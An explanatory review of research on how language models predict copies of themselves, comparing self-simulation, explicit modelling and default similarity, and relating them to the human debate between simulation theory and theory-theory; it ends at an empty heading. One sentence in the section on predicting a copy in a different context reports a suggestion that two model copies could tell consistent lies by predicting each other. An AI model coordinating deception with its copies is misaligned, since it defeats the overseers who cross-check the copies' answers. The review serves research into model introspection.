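# How AI systems predict copies of themselves: self-simulation and explicit modelling

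## What it means for a model to predict a copy of itself

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks that continue text. The companies behind them run many copies of the same model at once. One copy may answer a customer while another writes code and a third checks that code for mistakes. The copies have the same design but don't share memory. This is usually harmless, but some jobs depend on what another copy will do. Two copies building halves of one program may have to choose the same file name without communicating, and a copy checking another's work will do it better if it can predict where the other makes mistakes.

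The dispute over how a model could predict a copy's behaviour resembles an older one over whether people understand each other by imagining themselves in the other's place or by applying a theory of how people behave. For language models, there are three candidate explanations. A model might run its own decision process on the other copy's situation (self-simulation). It might reason from beliefs about how that copy, or AI assistants in general, tend to behave (explicit modelling). Or it might make no prediction and match the other copy only because the two behave alike (default similarity).

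### Weights, context and chance

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any text. A copy, or instance, is a separate run of a model with the same weights. A copy's context is everything it has received and written so far, including instructions, notes and conversation. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses π(a|s) for the probability that the model's next word is a when the text so far is s. The weights determine π.

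A forward pass is one run of the network from the context to these probabilities. The software then picks a word, adds it to the context and starts the next pass. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 1 the software draws words in proportion to their probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. Even at temperature 0, the same question can get different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. A server processes requests in batches whose size varies with load, and the batch size changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors.

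Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text becomes part of the context, so later passes can build on it and the model can do work that would not fit into a single pass.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) compares it with learning from context, in which the model holds the same material in a temporary memory computed from its context instead of in its weights. A note in one copy's context affects only that copy, whereas fine-tuning produces a different model.

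### Four targets

"Predicting itself" covers at least four tasks, and success at one of them is weak evidence about the others.

The closest target for a model to predict is its own next answer. Naphade and colleagues ask a model to name a particular word of its response to a prompt, anywhere from the first to the tenth, immediately and without written reasoning. In another of their tasks, the model must predict which side of an ethical dilemma it will take after reasoning at length, which may differ from the side it would pick immediately. If the answer follows in the same context, the model can make its prediction true by choosing an answer that fits. For example, after writing that the second letter of its chosen animal will be "a", it can go on to write "cat".

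*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests self-prediction using separate contexts. One run of the model receives a question that begins "Suppose you were asked the following" and must state some property of the answer it would give. Another run receives the bare question and answers it. Strictly speaking, the first run is therefore predicting a copy, though the literature calls this self-prediction.

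The next target is a copy in the same context. It has the same weights and the same text, so it has the same π, and whatever a model can work out about its own answer also holds for the copy, apart from differences due to random sampling. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) come close to this case in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked each of 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a letter, 50 times per question, with no memory shared between runs. They also prove the nearly obvious limiting case that two users who run the same deterministic algorithm on the same input always get the same answer.

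Predicting a copy in a different context is harder, because the predictor must correctly identify what the other copy has seen and set aside what only the predictor has seen. Binder and colleagues raise the possibility that two copies with different prompts could tell consistent lies by each reasoning about what the other would say. Setting knowledge aside is difficult. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked two models to decide cases such as loan applications as they would have without knowing the applicant's race or gender. On average, the instruction moved their answers further from those of a copy that lacked the information.

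The last case is a fine-tuned relative, whose weights started out the same as the predictor's but have since changed. The more training has changed the relative's behaviour, the less accurately the predictor can use its own decision process to predict it. Predicting oneself and predicting another model may differ only in degree. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an argument by Song and colleagues that models predict other models better the more those models resemble them, and that a model's success at predicting itself is just the extreme case. Experiments on self-prediction can also create relatives unintentionally. To train a model to predict itself, researchers record its answers and fine-tune it on them, but the fine-tuning changes the answers. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that such a model partly describes its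 own earlier version.

### What each explanation computes

In self-simulation, a model first computes π for the other copy's context, meaning the response it would give there, and then applies the question to that response. Binder and colleagues give the example of asking a model what the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount" would be. The simulated response is "Fuji", so the answer is "u". Because the computation uses the model's own weights, it can reflect quirks that no one has written down. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) therefore counts self-simulation as a form of privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an equally informed outside observer lacks. Models may not actually work this way, and Binder and colleagues call self-simulation a "speculated mechanism" on their conference poster.

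An explicit modeller predicts a copy's behaviour from a description of the copy's situation and beliefs about how assistants behave, such as that they decline this sort of request or tend to give way when a user objects. It never runs the decision process on that situation. Blandfort and Pawar describe the beliefs they detect as a theory of AI assistants in general, and suspect that models acquire it from the many texts about AI assistants in their training data. A model that relies on such a theory makes much the same prediction whichever assistant it is asked about. An explicit modeller could also use more specific beliefs and reason well from a record of its own past behaviour, but anyone else with that record could do the same.

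Under default similarity, the model computes its own answer to its own question, and no part of that computation is about the other copy. Answers can still match often. When nothing rewarded a match, Ballestero and colleagues found that two runs of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time on average, against 14% for two people. A reward for matching raised the models' figure to 72%, so the models do respond to the other player's presence in some way, though the increase alone doesn't show how. Default similarity can explain only matches. Its rivals are also meant to explain how a model could state what a copy in another situation will say, or choose something different from what the copy chooses.

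More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. It might simulate short answers, rely on general beliefs for long ones, and match its copies by default on everything else.

### Where a simulation can run

Binder and colleagues describe a simulation inside a single forward pass. Earlier layers of the network would arrive at "Fuji" and later layers at its second letter, "u", without the model writing anything in between. They did not let the models reason in writing before predicting, because they assumed that basic introspection does not depend on it, and they left it to later work to test whether such a simulation takes place. If the simulation is confined to one pass, that would explain why their models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a model probably cannot compose a whole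 review in one pass.

A model can also simulate itself in writing by drafting the answer, reading the draft and reporting the requested property. Blandfort and Pawar propose this as an experiment to test whether models can simulate themselves but do not do so unprompted. Researchers use the term "self-simulation" differently. Naphade and colleagues use it for the written kind, which they rule out by forbidding written reasoning so that they can look for a more direct underlying computation. Binder and colleagues use it for hidden simulation, which the model does not write out.

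Finally, a model can run the copy. Christian and Mazor gave their two models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy and returns its reply. This hardly counts as prediction, since the model observes the behaviour in question. The remaining errors come from chance and from badly written prompts. Sometimes a model passed on the facts of a case but left out the question, as though the fresh copy could see the conversation so far.

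### Cat, bear, bat

In an example from Binder and colleagues, a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If the model is instead asked what the second letter of its answer would be, an ideal self-simulator assigns 70% probability to "a", the second letter of both "cat" and "bat", and 30% to "e", the second letter of "bear".

A predictor that uses only what assistants usually say may answer quite differently. Suppose it estimates that assistants name a dog 50% of the time, a cat 30% and an elephant 20%. For the second letter of the animal's name, it will give "o" a probability of 50%, "a" 30% and "l" 20%. If it has to choose one letter, it will choose "o", which will always be wrong if the copy never names a dog.

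The ideal simulator will not always be right either. If it must name one letter, and it names "a" with probability q and "e" otherwise, its chance of being correct is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

The chance of a correct guess is greatest at q = 1, where it is 70%. More self-knowledge cannot raise it further, because the remaining uncertainty is in the draw, which has not happened yet. In general, the highest accuracy a single guess can have is the probability of the most likely answer. This limit therefore depends on the question as well as the model. It is 60% for predicting the animal, 70% for predicting the second letter of its name, and 100% for predicting whether it is a mammal.

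A model that simulates its copy by writing one draft at temperature 1 gets "a" in 70% of drafts and "e" in the rest, so q is 0.7 and the formula gives an expected score of 58%. This is lower than the 70% expected from always predicting "a", even though the model ran exactly the right process. A low score on sampled answers therefore does not by itself show that no simulation took place.

A test can avoid this ceiling in two ways. The first is to remove chance from the target by running the model at temperature 0. The model then always outputs "cat", the right letter is always "a", and the ceiling rises to 100%, or slightly less because server load introduces some variation. Binder and colleagues compute their main accuracy figures this way. The second is to keep the chance and score the whole distribution, which they also do, with 20 samples at temperature 1 for each prompt. This method can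 distinguish predictors that score the same on single guesses. A predictor that treats every assistant as always outputting "cat" will guess "a" and score 70%, the same as the ideal simulator. Asking both for probabilities reveals the difference, because the first puts "a" at 100%, which is 30 points too high.

### What a score has to beat

With only one prompt, always predicting "a" gives the highest possible accuracy, so a test needs many prompts before it can detect knowledge. Suppose a second prompt, used equally often, asks for a colour, and the model answers "blue" 90% of the time and "green" 10%. Across both prompts, the most common second letter is "l", and always predicting it gives 45% accuracy. Predicting the most likely letter for each prompt gives 80%, the average of 70% and 90%. Only the range between 45% and 80% measures whether predictions respond to the prompt.

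Binder and colleagues use this constant guess as their baseline and count any self-prediction that fails to beat it as a failure. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, then 80% accuracy at predicting "odd or even" is worth nothing. Blandfort and Pawar report the same baseline for four models that they fine-tuned on properties of their own answers:

| Model | Always the most common answer | Self-prediction before training | Self-prediction after training |
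|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.2% | 45.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 42.6% | 34.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 38.7% | 52.9% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.4% |

Before training for the task, Llama scored 45.8%, less than three points above the baseline in the first column, which comes from always guessing the same answer. Its score is therefore little evidence of self-knowledge. Qwen scored below the baseline before training, while DeepSeek scored well above it.

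All these figures concern the answer to one prompt. A model may also have to predict a tendency, such as how often it abandons correct answers in a given school subject when the user pushes back. Researchers can only estimate such rates from a limited number of trials, so here too a perfect predictor would fall short of a perfect score. Blandfort and Pawar use simulation to estimate the correlation a perfect predictor could reach, and report results as a share of it. They exclude cases where the measured behaviour is too noisy or too uniform to rank. They treat predicting single answers and predicting tendencies as separate abilities. The training used for the results in the table greatly improved predictions about single prompts but barely changed predictions about tendencies.

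A predictor that beats the constant guess must be using the prompt, but it may still know nothing about the particular model. Anyone who expects assistants in general to say "cat" and "blue" also reaches the full 80% in the two-prompt test. To distinguish knowledge of the particular model from general beliefs about assistants, researchers also need to compare the predictor with an outsider that has seen the same evidence. Binder and colleagues therefore train a second model on the first model's answers and check whether the first predicts itself (self-prediction) better than the second predicts it (cross-prediction). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results as mixed across studies that have looked for privileged access in this and other ways.

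## Simulation theory and theory-theory in the study of human minds

Since the 1980s, philosophers and psychologists have argued over how people work out what others think and will do next, an ability they call mindreading or folk psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes there are none at home but some at the local grocery. Someone who knows this can predict where he will go. Theory-theorists think people make such predictions by applying a body of knowledge about how minds work, while simulation theorists think people run their own thought processes as if they were in the other person's situation. In language models, explicit modelling corresponds to theory-theory and self-simulation to simulation theory.

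### Theory-theory

Suppose Anna knows that Ben wants a copy of *The New York Times* and that he believes the corner shop sells it. According to theory-theory, she also knows the general principle that people normally decide to take an action if they believe it will get them something they want. She infers Ben's decision to go to the shop from this principle and the two facts about him, without considering what she would do in his place.

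Most people could not state the principles they use. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, treat the theory as largely tacit, as linguists treat the grammar that speakers follow but cannot put into words. They also use the word "theory" loosely. In *Second Thoughts on Simulation* (1995), they allow that the theory might contain no laws like those of science, only rules of thumb and typical cases, much like knowledge of cooking or good manners. People might store it as something like sentences, or as connections in a neural network. The essential claim is that people have information about psychology, true or false, and that their predictions depend on it.

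Theory-theorists disagree about where this information comes from. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argue that children build their theory as scientists do, by collecting evidence, forming hypotheses and revising them. Others, including Brian Scholl and Alan Leslie, think much of it is innate.

### Simulation theory

Robert Gordon and Jane Heal set out the modern version of simulation theory in separate papers in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became an influential defender of it in 1989. On their view Anna has no need of a principle about decisions, because she already has a system that makes them. She can use it to predict Ben's choice in four steps:

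1. She imagines wanting the newspaper and believing that the shop sells it. These are pretend inputs, since Anna herself may dislike the paper and may know that the shop has sold out.
2. She feeds them into her own decision process after taking it offline, which means disconnecting it from the systems that turn decisions into action.
3. The process produces a pretend decision to go to the shop.
4. She attributes that decision to Ben and expects him to go.

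All of this may happen unconsciously, so that Anna notices only the prediction. She could use the same steps to predict her own behaviour. To find out what she would do if there were a burglar in the basement, she can give her decision process the pretend belief that there is one.

Stich and Nichols, who reject simulation theory, explain it with an analogy. An engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory or put a model of the plane in a wind tunnel and watch. Imagining the wind tunnel would not help, because the engineer's imagination could draw only on what the engineer already knew about planes. Imagination can help in predicting a person, because the predictor has a real human mind to run.

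Simulation theorists disagree about the fourth step. Goldman's 2006 book *Simulating Minds* describes three stages: Anna simulates Ben's state, recognises by introspection what kind of state she has produced, and then judges that Ben is in it. Gordon thinks she can find out what Ben believes without introspection, by imagining being him and asking about the world as he sees it. For example, to learn whether Ben thinks it will rain, she asks, from his point of view, whether it will rain.

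The psychologist Paul Harris described an even simpler procedure. People are good at predicting which sentences other English speakers will find ungrammatical, and Harris explains this by saying that they notice how each sentence sounds to them and assume others will agree. Stich and Nichols accept this, and think people use the same method to predict how a colleague would answer a factual question. The predictor needs no pretend inputs, because they answer the real question themselves and assume the colleague would give the same answer. They do need pretence when the two disagree. Suppose Sven believes that all Italians like pasta and has just met Maria, who is Italian. To predict by simulation what he will say about Maria's tastes, someone who doesn't share his belief has to reason from it anyway, then attribute the conclusion to Sven without accepting it.

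### The argument from cognitive penetrability

Stich and Nichols looked for cases in which the two theories would lead to different predictions. An ability is cognitively penetrable, in their sense, if a person's knowledge or ignorance of the subject affects how well they do. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If people predict choices by running their own decision process on the right inputs, any quirk in that process will show up in the prediction, whether or not they know about the quirk.
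2. If people predict choices from a theory, they will miss any quirk that the theory leaves out.
3. People do miss some quirks, in predicting both others and themselves.
4. In those cases, therefore, they are using a theory.

Their best-known example comes from a 1975 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer. Office workers paid $1 each for a lottery ticket with a picture of a football player on it. According to Clark and Wohl (2021), *Langer’s Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, 27 workers chose their ticket from an array and 26 took the one they were given. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. The choosers asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, the same figures that Stich and Nichols quote from a 1980 book by Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross. The prize was about $50, so a ticket was worth about $1 whether or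 not its owner had chosen it. Stich several times described the set-up to large undergraduate classes and asked what price they would want in each case, and almost none of the students predicted the difference.

A classroom description of the lottery leaves out a great deal, so Nichols and Stich ran a fuller version with Leslie and David Klein. *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* (Nichols, Stich and Leslie, 1995) describes the experiment. They repeated the lottery and found a difference in selling prices. Other people watched a videotape that included the handing out of tickets, a grammar exercise that filled the time, and the request for a price. These observers had to predict the price the ticket holder would write down, and their predictions did not show the difference.

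Anton Kühberger and colleagues replied in 1995 with four experiments. *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, quotes them as saying that none reproduced the effect and that the literature contained no replication of Langer's lottery study. They suspected that the effect, if it exists, depends on an unknown combination of factors, such as how the experimenter deals with the ticket holder. An experimenter who doesn't know these factors cannot be sure of having conveyed them to the observers.

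Nichols and colleagues answered that their own ticket holders did show the effect, and that the tape contained every factor Kühberger's group had proposed. Observers using simulation should therefore have predicted the right prices, even if the effect is hard to obtain elsewhere. This argument holds only if the difference between the two groups of ticket holders was not due to chance, since nobody could simulate a chance difference. If choosing a ticket has no real effect on its price, the observers who predicted no difference were right.

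Langer's explanation, that choosers felt more likely to win, looks weaker after later research. Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, reported in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2020), and found that choosing rarely has that effect. They also point out that people may be reluctant to part with a ticket they chose even if they don't think it is more likely to win. The gap in prices could therefore be real even if the illusion is not, and only the prices matter to the dispute over simulation. Still, because the effect itself is uncertain, it is a poor way to test other theories.

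A study by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler avoids this difficulty because it relies on the endowment effect, a robust tendency to value an object more once one owns it. They showed a university class a mug with the university's logo. About half the students, picked at random, imagined owning the mug and stated whether they would trade it for various sums. Then everyone received a mug and made the same choices for real. In one group, students predicted an average selling price of $3.73 but then asked for $5.40. Students who had not made predictions asked for $6.46. Nichols and colleagues note that a difference between two people's minds cannot explain the error, since each student was predicting their own choice.

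Simulation theorists can reply that the students' decision process was sound but had the wrong inputs. Owning a mug may create an attachment that imagining it does not, in which case the simulation lacked what raises the price. Nichols and colleagues object that if people cannot even pretend to own a mug, it is a mystery why their predictions are right as often as they are. But everyday predictions may mostly concern choices that depend on plain beliefs and desires, which are easier to pretend to have than a new attachment. Still, unless simulation theorists can say in advance which inputs people fail to supply, they can use this reply to explain away any wrong prediction.

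Heal objected to using cognitive penetrability to decide between the theories. Her opponents Nichols and Stich eventually agreed in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, because what people know can also affect the mechanisms that simulation theorists propose. For instance, if Anna had read about the mugs, she might add some pretend attachment to her inputs. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1997) go further and argue that "simulation" covers so many different processes that there is little point in asking which theory is right.

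### Egocentric error and the need for a similar target

If Anna knows that the shop has sold out of newspapers and Ben doesn't, she has to keep that fact out of her simulation, or she will wrongly predict that he will stay at home. This would be an egocentric error, in which the predictor attributes to someone else the state she would be in herself. Simulation theorists expect such errors to be common. On their account, people start by assuming that others think as they do, adjust only when they notice a relevant difference, and find it hard to shut out their own beliefs. They cite the curse of knowledge, the well-documented tendency to assume that other people know what we know.

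Some mistakes that children make fit this account. In an experiment by Josef Perner and colleagues, which Stich and Nichols describe, three-year-olds saw a box of Smarties, said that it contained Smarties, and then found that it contained a pencil. Most of the younger ones failed to predict that a friend who saw the closed box would also expect Smarties. We would expect this mistake if the children's own knowledge of the pencil influenced their predictions.

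Children also make the opposite of an egocentric mistake, denying that another person knows something they know themselves. Heinz Wimmer and colleagues showed a child and another person a container that held only chocolate nuts. An experimenter then moved one item into a bag out of the other person's sight, and told that person about the move. Both could therefore infer that the bag held a chocolate nut. Four-year-olds made such inferences themselves, but most of them denied that the other person knew what was in the bag. Stich and Nichols think these children had an incomplete theory of mind, because they had not yet learned that people can come to know things by inference. The result is awkward for simulation theory, because the children had the right inputs and a working inference process of their own.

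Simulation also requires the predictor and the target to work in much the same way. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher doubts that it could explain how well people understand each other, because their motives and beliefs vary so much. Simulation theorists answer that people perceive and reason alike, and that predictors can adjust the inputs to account for much of the remaining difference. Someone predicting an acquaintance's vote may start with the candidate they would choose themselves, then recall things the acquaintance has said and imagine making the decision as that sort of person. With enough adjustment, however, it becomes unclear whether the prediction comes from simulation in the predictor's own mind or from the predictor's beliefs about such people.

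### The threat of collapse

Daniel Dennett had raised a version of this worry in 1987. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on his knowledge of physics. He saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different. If it isn't, what people call simulation is really a way of applying a theory.

Heal and Goldman replied that people, unlike bridges, closely resemble the person predicting them, so Anna can predict Ben's decision by running her own decision process, without knowing how it works. Frank Jackson objected that she must then assume that Ben resembles her, and that this assumption is itself a small theory of people. But the method can depend on a resemblance that Anna has never thought about.

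Martin Davies and Tony Stone have examined a subtler version of the worry, which concerns tacit knowledge. If people can know a theory without being able to state it, it may be enough that their inner workings have the same structure as the theory. Anna's decision process takes her from wanting something, and believing that an action will get it, to deciding on the action. The theory-theorist's principle describes the same pattern, so by this standard her decision process already contains the principle, and running the process offline means using a theory.

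Whatever the process is called, using one system for both decisions and predictions differs from using two. If Anna simulates, she predicts with the same system that makes her decisions. If she uses a theory in the ordinary sense, she has a separate body of information about decisions, which can be wrong without affecting her own decisions. Harris, using grammar as an example, found it hard to believe that English speakers have one grammar for judging sentences and another, designed to give the same results, for predicting other speakers' judgements.

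Heal prefers to define simulation without referring to mechanisms. She imagines a mind with a second decision system that follows the same logic as the first but accepts only pretend inputs. If using this second system counts as simulation, then simulation does not require a single system that handles both real and pretend inputs. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft reply that it is simpler to assume a single system.

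Nichols, Stich and colleagues warn in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* that evidence that people imagine events step by step is not enough to support Gordon and Goldman, because people might be working through a theory. A computer program can simulate a forest fire in this way, by running a theory of fires made up of equations for wind, moisture and tree density.

### Hybrid accounts

Most researchers now think that people use both simulation and theory, though they disagree about which matters more. In their 2003 book *Mindreading*, Nichols and Stich argue that people rely mainly on information about minds and supplement it with simulation. Goldman's 2006 account treats simulation as the main method, with theory in a supporting role.

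Heal thinks that people simulate another person's thinking when one thought leads to another for a reason, as when someone who wants sushi, and believes that a certain restaurant delivers it, decides to call. She thinks they need a theory when the cause is not a reason, as when a drug changes someone's mood. A person can't work out the drug's effect by imagining it, and taking the drug to find out would not be mental simulation.

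Evidence from brain disease suggests that even a single ability can involve both simulation and theory. People with Huntington's disease often have difficulty feeling disgust and recognising it in other people's faces, although they know what disgust is and perceive faces normally. This is what one would expect if people recognise a disgusted face by partly reproducing the feeling. Yet the same patients can still attribute disgust from other visual cues. The philosopher Luca Barlassina concludes that people use simulation to recognise disgust in faces but need a theory to attribute it from other cues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that there is a consensus that both matter, but too little evidence to settle what each contributes.

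### Knowing one's own mind

Defenders of the interpretive view of self-knowledge think that people work out their own mental states much as they work out other people's, by interpreting behaviour and the circumstances in which it occurs. On this view, people need a theory or a simulation for their own minds too, because they cannot observe them directly.

Nisbett and Timothy Wilson supplied the classic evidence in 1977. Shoppers compared garments in a row, not knowing that they were identical, and strongly favoured those on the right. When asked whether position had influenced their choice, nearly all the shoppers denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own behaviour using general beliefs about what causes such behaviour, so an onlooker with the same beliefs would give the same explanation. However, this evidence is about knowledge of causes, and a shopper who is wrong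 about why she prefers a garment can still know which one she prefers.

Gopnik extended the interpretive view to beliefs in 1993 because young children misreport their own recent false beliefs at about the same age as they misjudge other people's. Perner's Smarties experiment does not fit this pattern neatly, since more than half of the children who were wrong about the friend's belief correctly remembered that they had expected Smarties themselves.

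The most developed version is in Peter Carruthers's *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). On his account, people have direct access to what they sense and imagine, including the words they say to themselves, but have to interpret this material to learn what they believe, intend or have decided. He argues that if people read other minds by first introspecting their own, as Goldman proposes, there should be people or animals that can introspect but cannot read other minds, and he finds no such cases.

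Goldman holds that people detect their own mental states through an inner sense, without inferring them from behaviour. Gordon relies on an idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who observed that people find out whether they believe something by asking whether it is true. Someone who wonders whether she believes that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield thinks about the cities, not herself. Carruthers accepts that this may work for beliefs, but doubts that it can tell people what they intend, fear or wonder about.

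Self-knowledge of Evans's kind may develop before knowledge of others. In another of Wimmer's experiments, two children sat on either side of a closed box, and one of them looked inside. Three-year-olds who had looked said correctly that they knew what was in it. When the other child had looked, most three-year-olds said that the other child did not know. Wimmer's group concluded that the children answered the question about themselves by checking whether they had an answer, and that this check could not tell them what anyone else knew.

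### Telling the two routes apart

A correct prediction seldom reveals how the predictor arrived at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a super-reasoner called Rosanna who knows so much about vision that she can work out in detail what an imagined banana should look like. Her mental image could match the one that another person forms by reusing the visual system, although the two processes have nothing in common. To separate the routes, researchers need situations in which they lead to different results, and the debate about people suggests several that would apply to any predictor:

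| Situation | If the predictor simulates | If the predictor uses a theory |
|---|---|---|
| The choice depends on a quirk that the predictor has never learned about | The prediction includes the quirk, given the right inputs | The prediction misses the quirk |
| The predictor learns a new generalisation about behaviour, true or false | The prediction need not change | The prediction changes to fit |
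| The predictor knows something that the target does not | That knowledge tends to leak in | It stays out if the theory covers who knows what |
| The target is unusual | Errors lean towards what the predictor would do | Errors lean towards what the theory treats as typical |
| The predictor's own decision process changes | Predictions about others change too | Predictions about others stay the same until the theory changes |
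| An outsider with the same evidence and beliefs predicts the predictor | The predictor does better than the outsider | The two do equally well |

The quirk test gives clearer evidence when the predictor succeeds than when it fails. A failure may only mean that the inputs were wrong, as the mug study shows, but a correct prediction of a quirk the predictor could not have learned about is hard to explain as the use of a theory. Researchers therefore need quirks that appear in no description available to the predictor.

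The tests based on the direction of errors work only if the predictor would behave differently from a typical target. If Anna is typical herself, an egocentric error and a stereotyped one will look the same.

Researchers who change a predictor's decision process can compare the predictor with its earlier state, which removes many other differences. The change must leave the predictor's general knowledge intact, or predictions made from a theory would shift too. The Huntington's cases come close to meeting this condition, because the patients lost much of the feeling of disgust but kept their knowledge of it.

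## The view that a model predicts itself by running itself

To explain their results, Binder and colleagues propose that a network first computes the answer it would give and then computes the property in question, within a single forward pass. They did not look for these two steps inside the network.

If a model predicts itself by running its own decision process, it should do better than an outsider trained on examples of its behaviour, because the outsider will tend to miss any quirk that the examples don't reveal. Researchers could check this from outside the model.

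### Llama against GPT-4o

The main experiment, from 2024, used Meta's Llama 70B and three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, all of which newer models have since overtaken. With Llama as the model to be predicted, it went as follows:

1. The researchers recorded Llama's answers to questions from six datasets. Some questions asked it to finish a sentence from Wikipedia or continue a list of countries. Others asked it to choose between two courses of action, such as raising prices or leaving them alone.
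2. They fine-tuned Llama on about 30,000 questions about properties of its answers, such as the second letter, whether a number was even, or whether a choice was the wealth-seeking one.
3. This training slightly changed Llama's answers. The researchers therefore recorded the answers of the retrained Llama, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of questions about those.
4. They tested both models on six other datasets, which included lists of animals, sentences from stories and exam questions. Neither model could reason in writing before it predicted.

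The third step gives GPT-4o a slight advantage, since its examples came from the model it had to predict, while Llama's came from an earlier version of itself. Llama nevertheless predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, against 31.8% for GPT-4o. When the researchers swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, against 36.6% for Llama. If one model were better overall at this kind of question, it should have been more accurate in both tests.

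GPT-3.5's advantage over other models in predicting its own behavior was only 0.8 percentage points on the new datasets. On the datasets used in training, stronger models predicted it better than it predicted itself.

Training GPT-4o on more examples of Llama's behaviour did not make it as accurate as Llama was at predicting itself. Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30.8% after 1,000 examples to 35.2% after 10,000, but was 35.1% after 30,000, still more than 13 points below Llama's own score. Rewording the questions also made little difference. The training questions asked what "you" would answer, which might have confused GPT-4o. When the researchers replaced "you" with "another model" in a test with GPT-4 as the target, GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy.

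A third possibility is that training made the models' behaviour more uniform and so easier to predict. But the advantage remained when the researchers used only prompts on which the trained and untrained models' answers varied about equally.

Before training, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 32.6% accuracy and Llama with 26.4%. Only GPT-4o beat the constant guess, and only slightly. In the forum discussion *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a commenter objects that a question about a hypothetical answer is close to a rephrasing of the original question. The reply is that untrained models would then do well at it. But untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions or answered them in the wrong form, and Binder and colleagues counted those responses as errors, which weakens the reply. Some of the improvement from training may therefore come from learning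 to give a valid answer. The comparison with the outsider avoids this problem because the trained models almost always complied.

Fine-tuning could also have created an ability that ordinary models lack. Naphade and colleagues tested models that had not been trained to predict themselves, using tasks such as naming a particular word in a future response. On average, these models still predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021).

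### Outsiders that predicted themselves

Binder and colleagues also compared each model's predictions with the answers of every model in the study, including its own. The comparison contains some of the best evidence for simulation:

| Predictor | Trained to predict | Matches that model's answers | Matches its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Llama 70B | 32% | 42% |
| Llama 70B | GPT-4o | 37% | 45% |

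After GPT-4o was trained on thousands of examples of Llama's answers, its predictions of Llama still matched its own answers better than Llama's. In a person, this would be an egocentric error. We would expect this pattern if GPT-4o computes its own answer and training only partly corrects the result. If it had instead built a separate theory of Llama from the examples, we would have no particular reason to expect its mistakes to resemble its own answers.

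A language model's predictions are hard to separate from its behavior because the same weights produce both its answers and its estimate of how an assistant would probably continue the text. A model that predicts what a typical assistant would say may arrive at its own answer, even if nothing in the network represents that answer as the model's own.

If Song and colleagues are right that predicting oneself is just the extreme case of predicting a similar model, that is evidence against a special channel for self-knowledge. It is still consistent with simulation, which should work on any target that behaves enough like the predictor. A simulator that predicted itself well but a near-identical model badly would be harder to explain.

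In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what kinds of text activate particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. Another model rated how well the descriptions matched reference ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own patterns, negligibly different from its close relative Llama-3-8B (77.0) and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions (77.1). Qwen3-8B, from another family, scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, but 74.1 after the researchers aligned its internal representations with those of the smaller model. In this task, compatible internals mattered more than being the same model or a more capable one.

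Models do not show an advantage on every question about themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study in which Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared their judgements with the probabilities that models assign to those sentences. A model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models. A model can evidently have information in its network that its answers to direct questions do not reflect.

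### Predicting the odds

The training data included only the most likely answer to each question, not how likely the alternatives were. If a model had learned only which answers it gives, its predictions would carry no information about its second most likely answer. Binder and colleagues therefore compared the distribution of a model's predictions with the distribution of its answers, using the repeated sampling at temperature 1 described earlier.

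They measured the typical gap between the two with the mean absolute deviation, which is 0 for a perfect match. For the second letter of the next animal in a list, Llama's figure fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training. GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, did much worse, at 21.3. The trained models also gave reasonable weight to their second and third most likely answers. GPT-4o showed similar results for several other properties, but the effect was weaker for Llama outside this task.

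Simulation explains this neatly. When answering, the network computes a probability for every possible next word, so a model that predicts itself by running the same computation also has the probabilities of the alternatives. Binder and colleagues conclude that the models probably simulate a range of possible answers instead of a single one. Explicit modelling would require Llama to have stored fairly precise estimates of how often it outputs "cat" or "bear" after a given list of animals, although training never gave it those frequencies.

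### Answers too long to simulate

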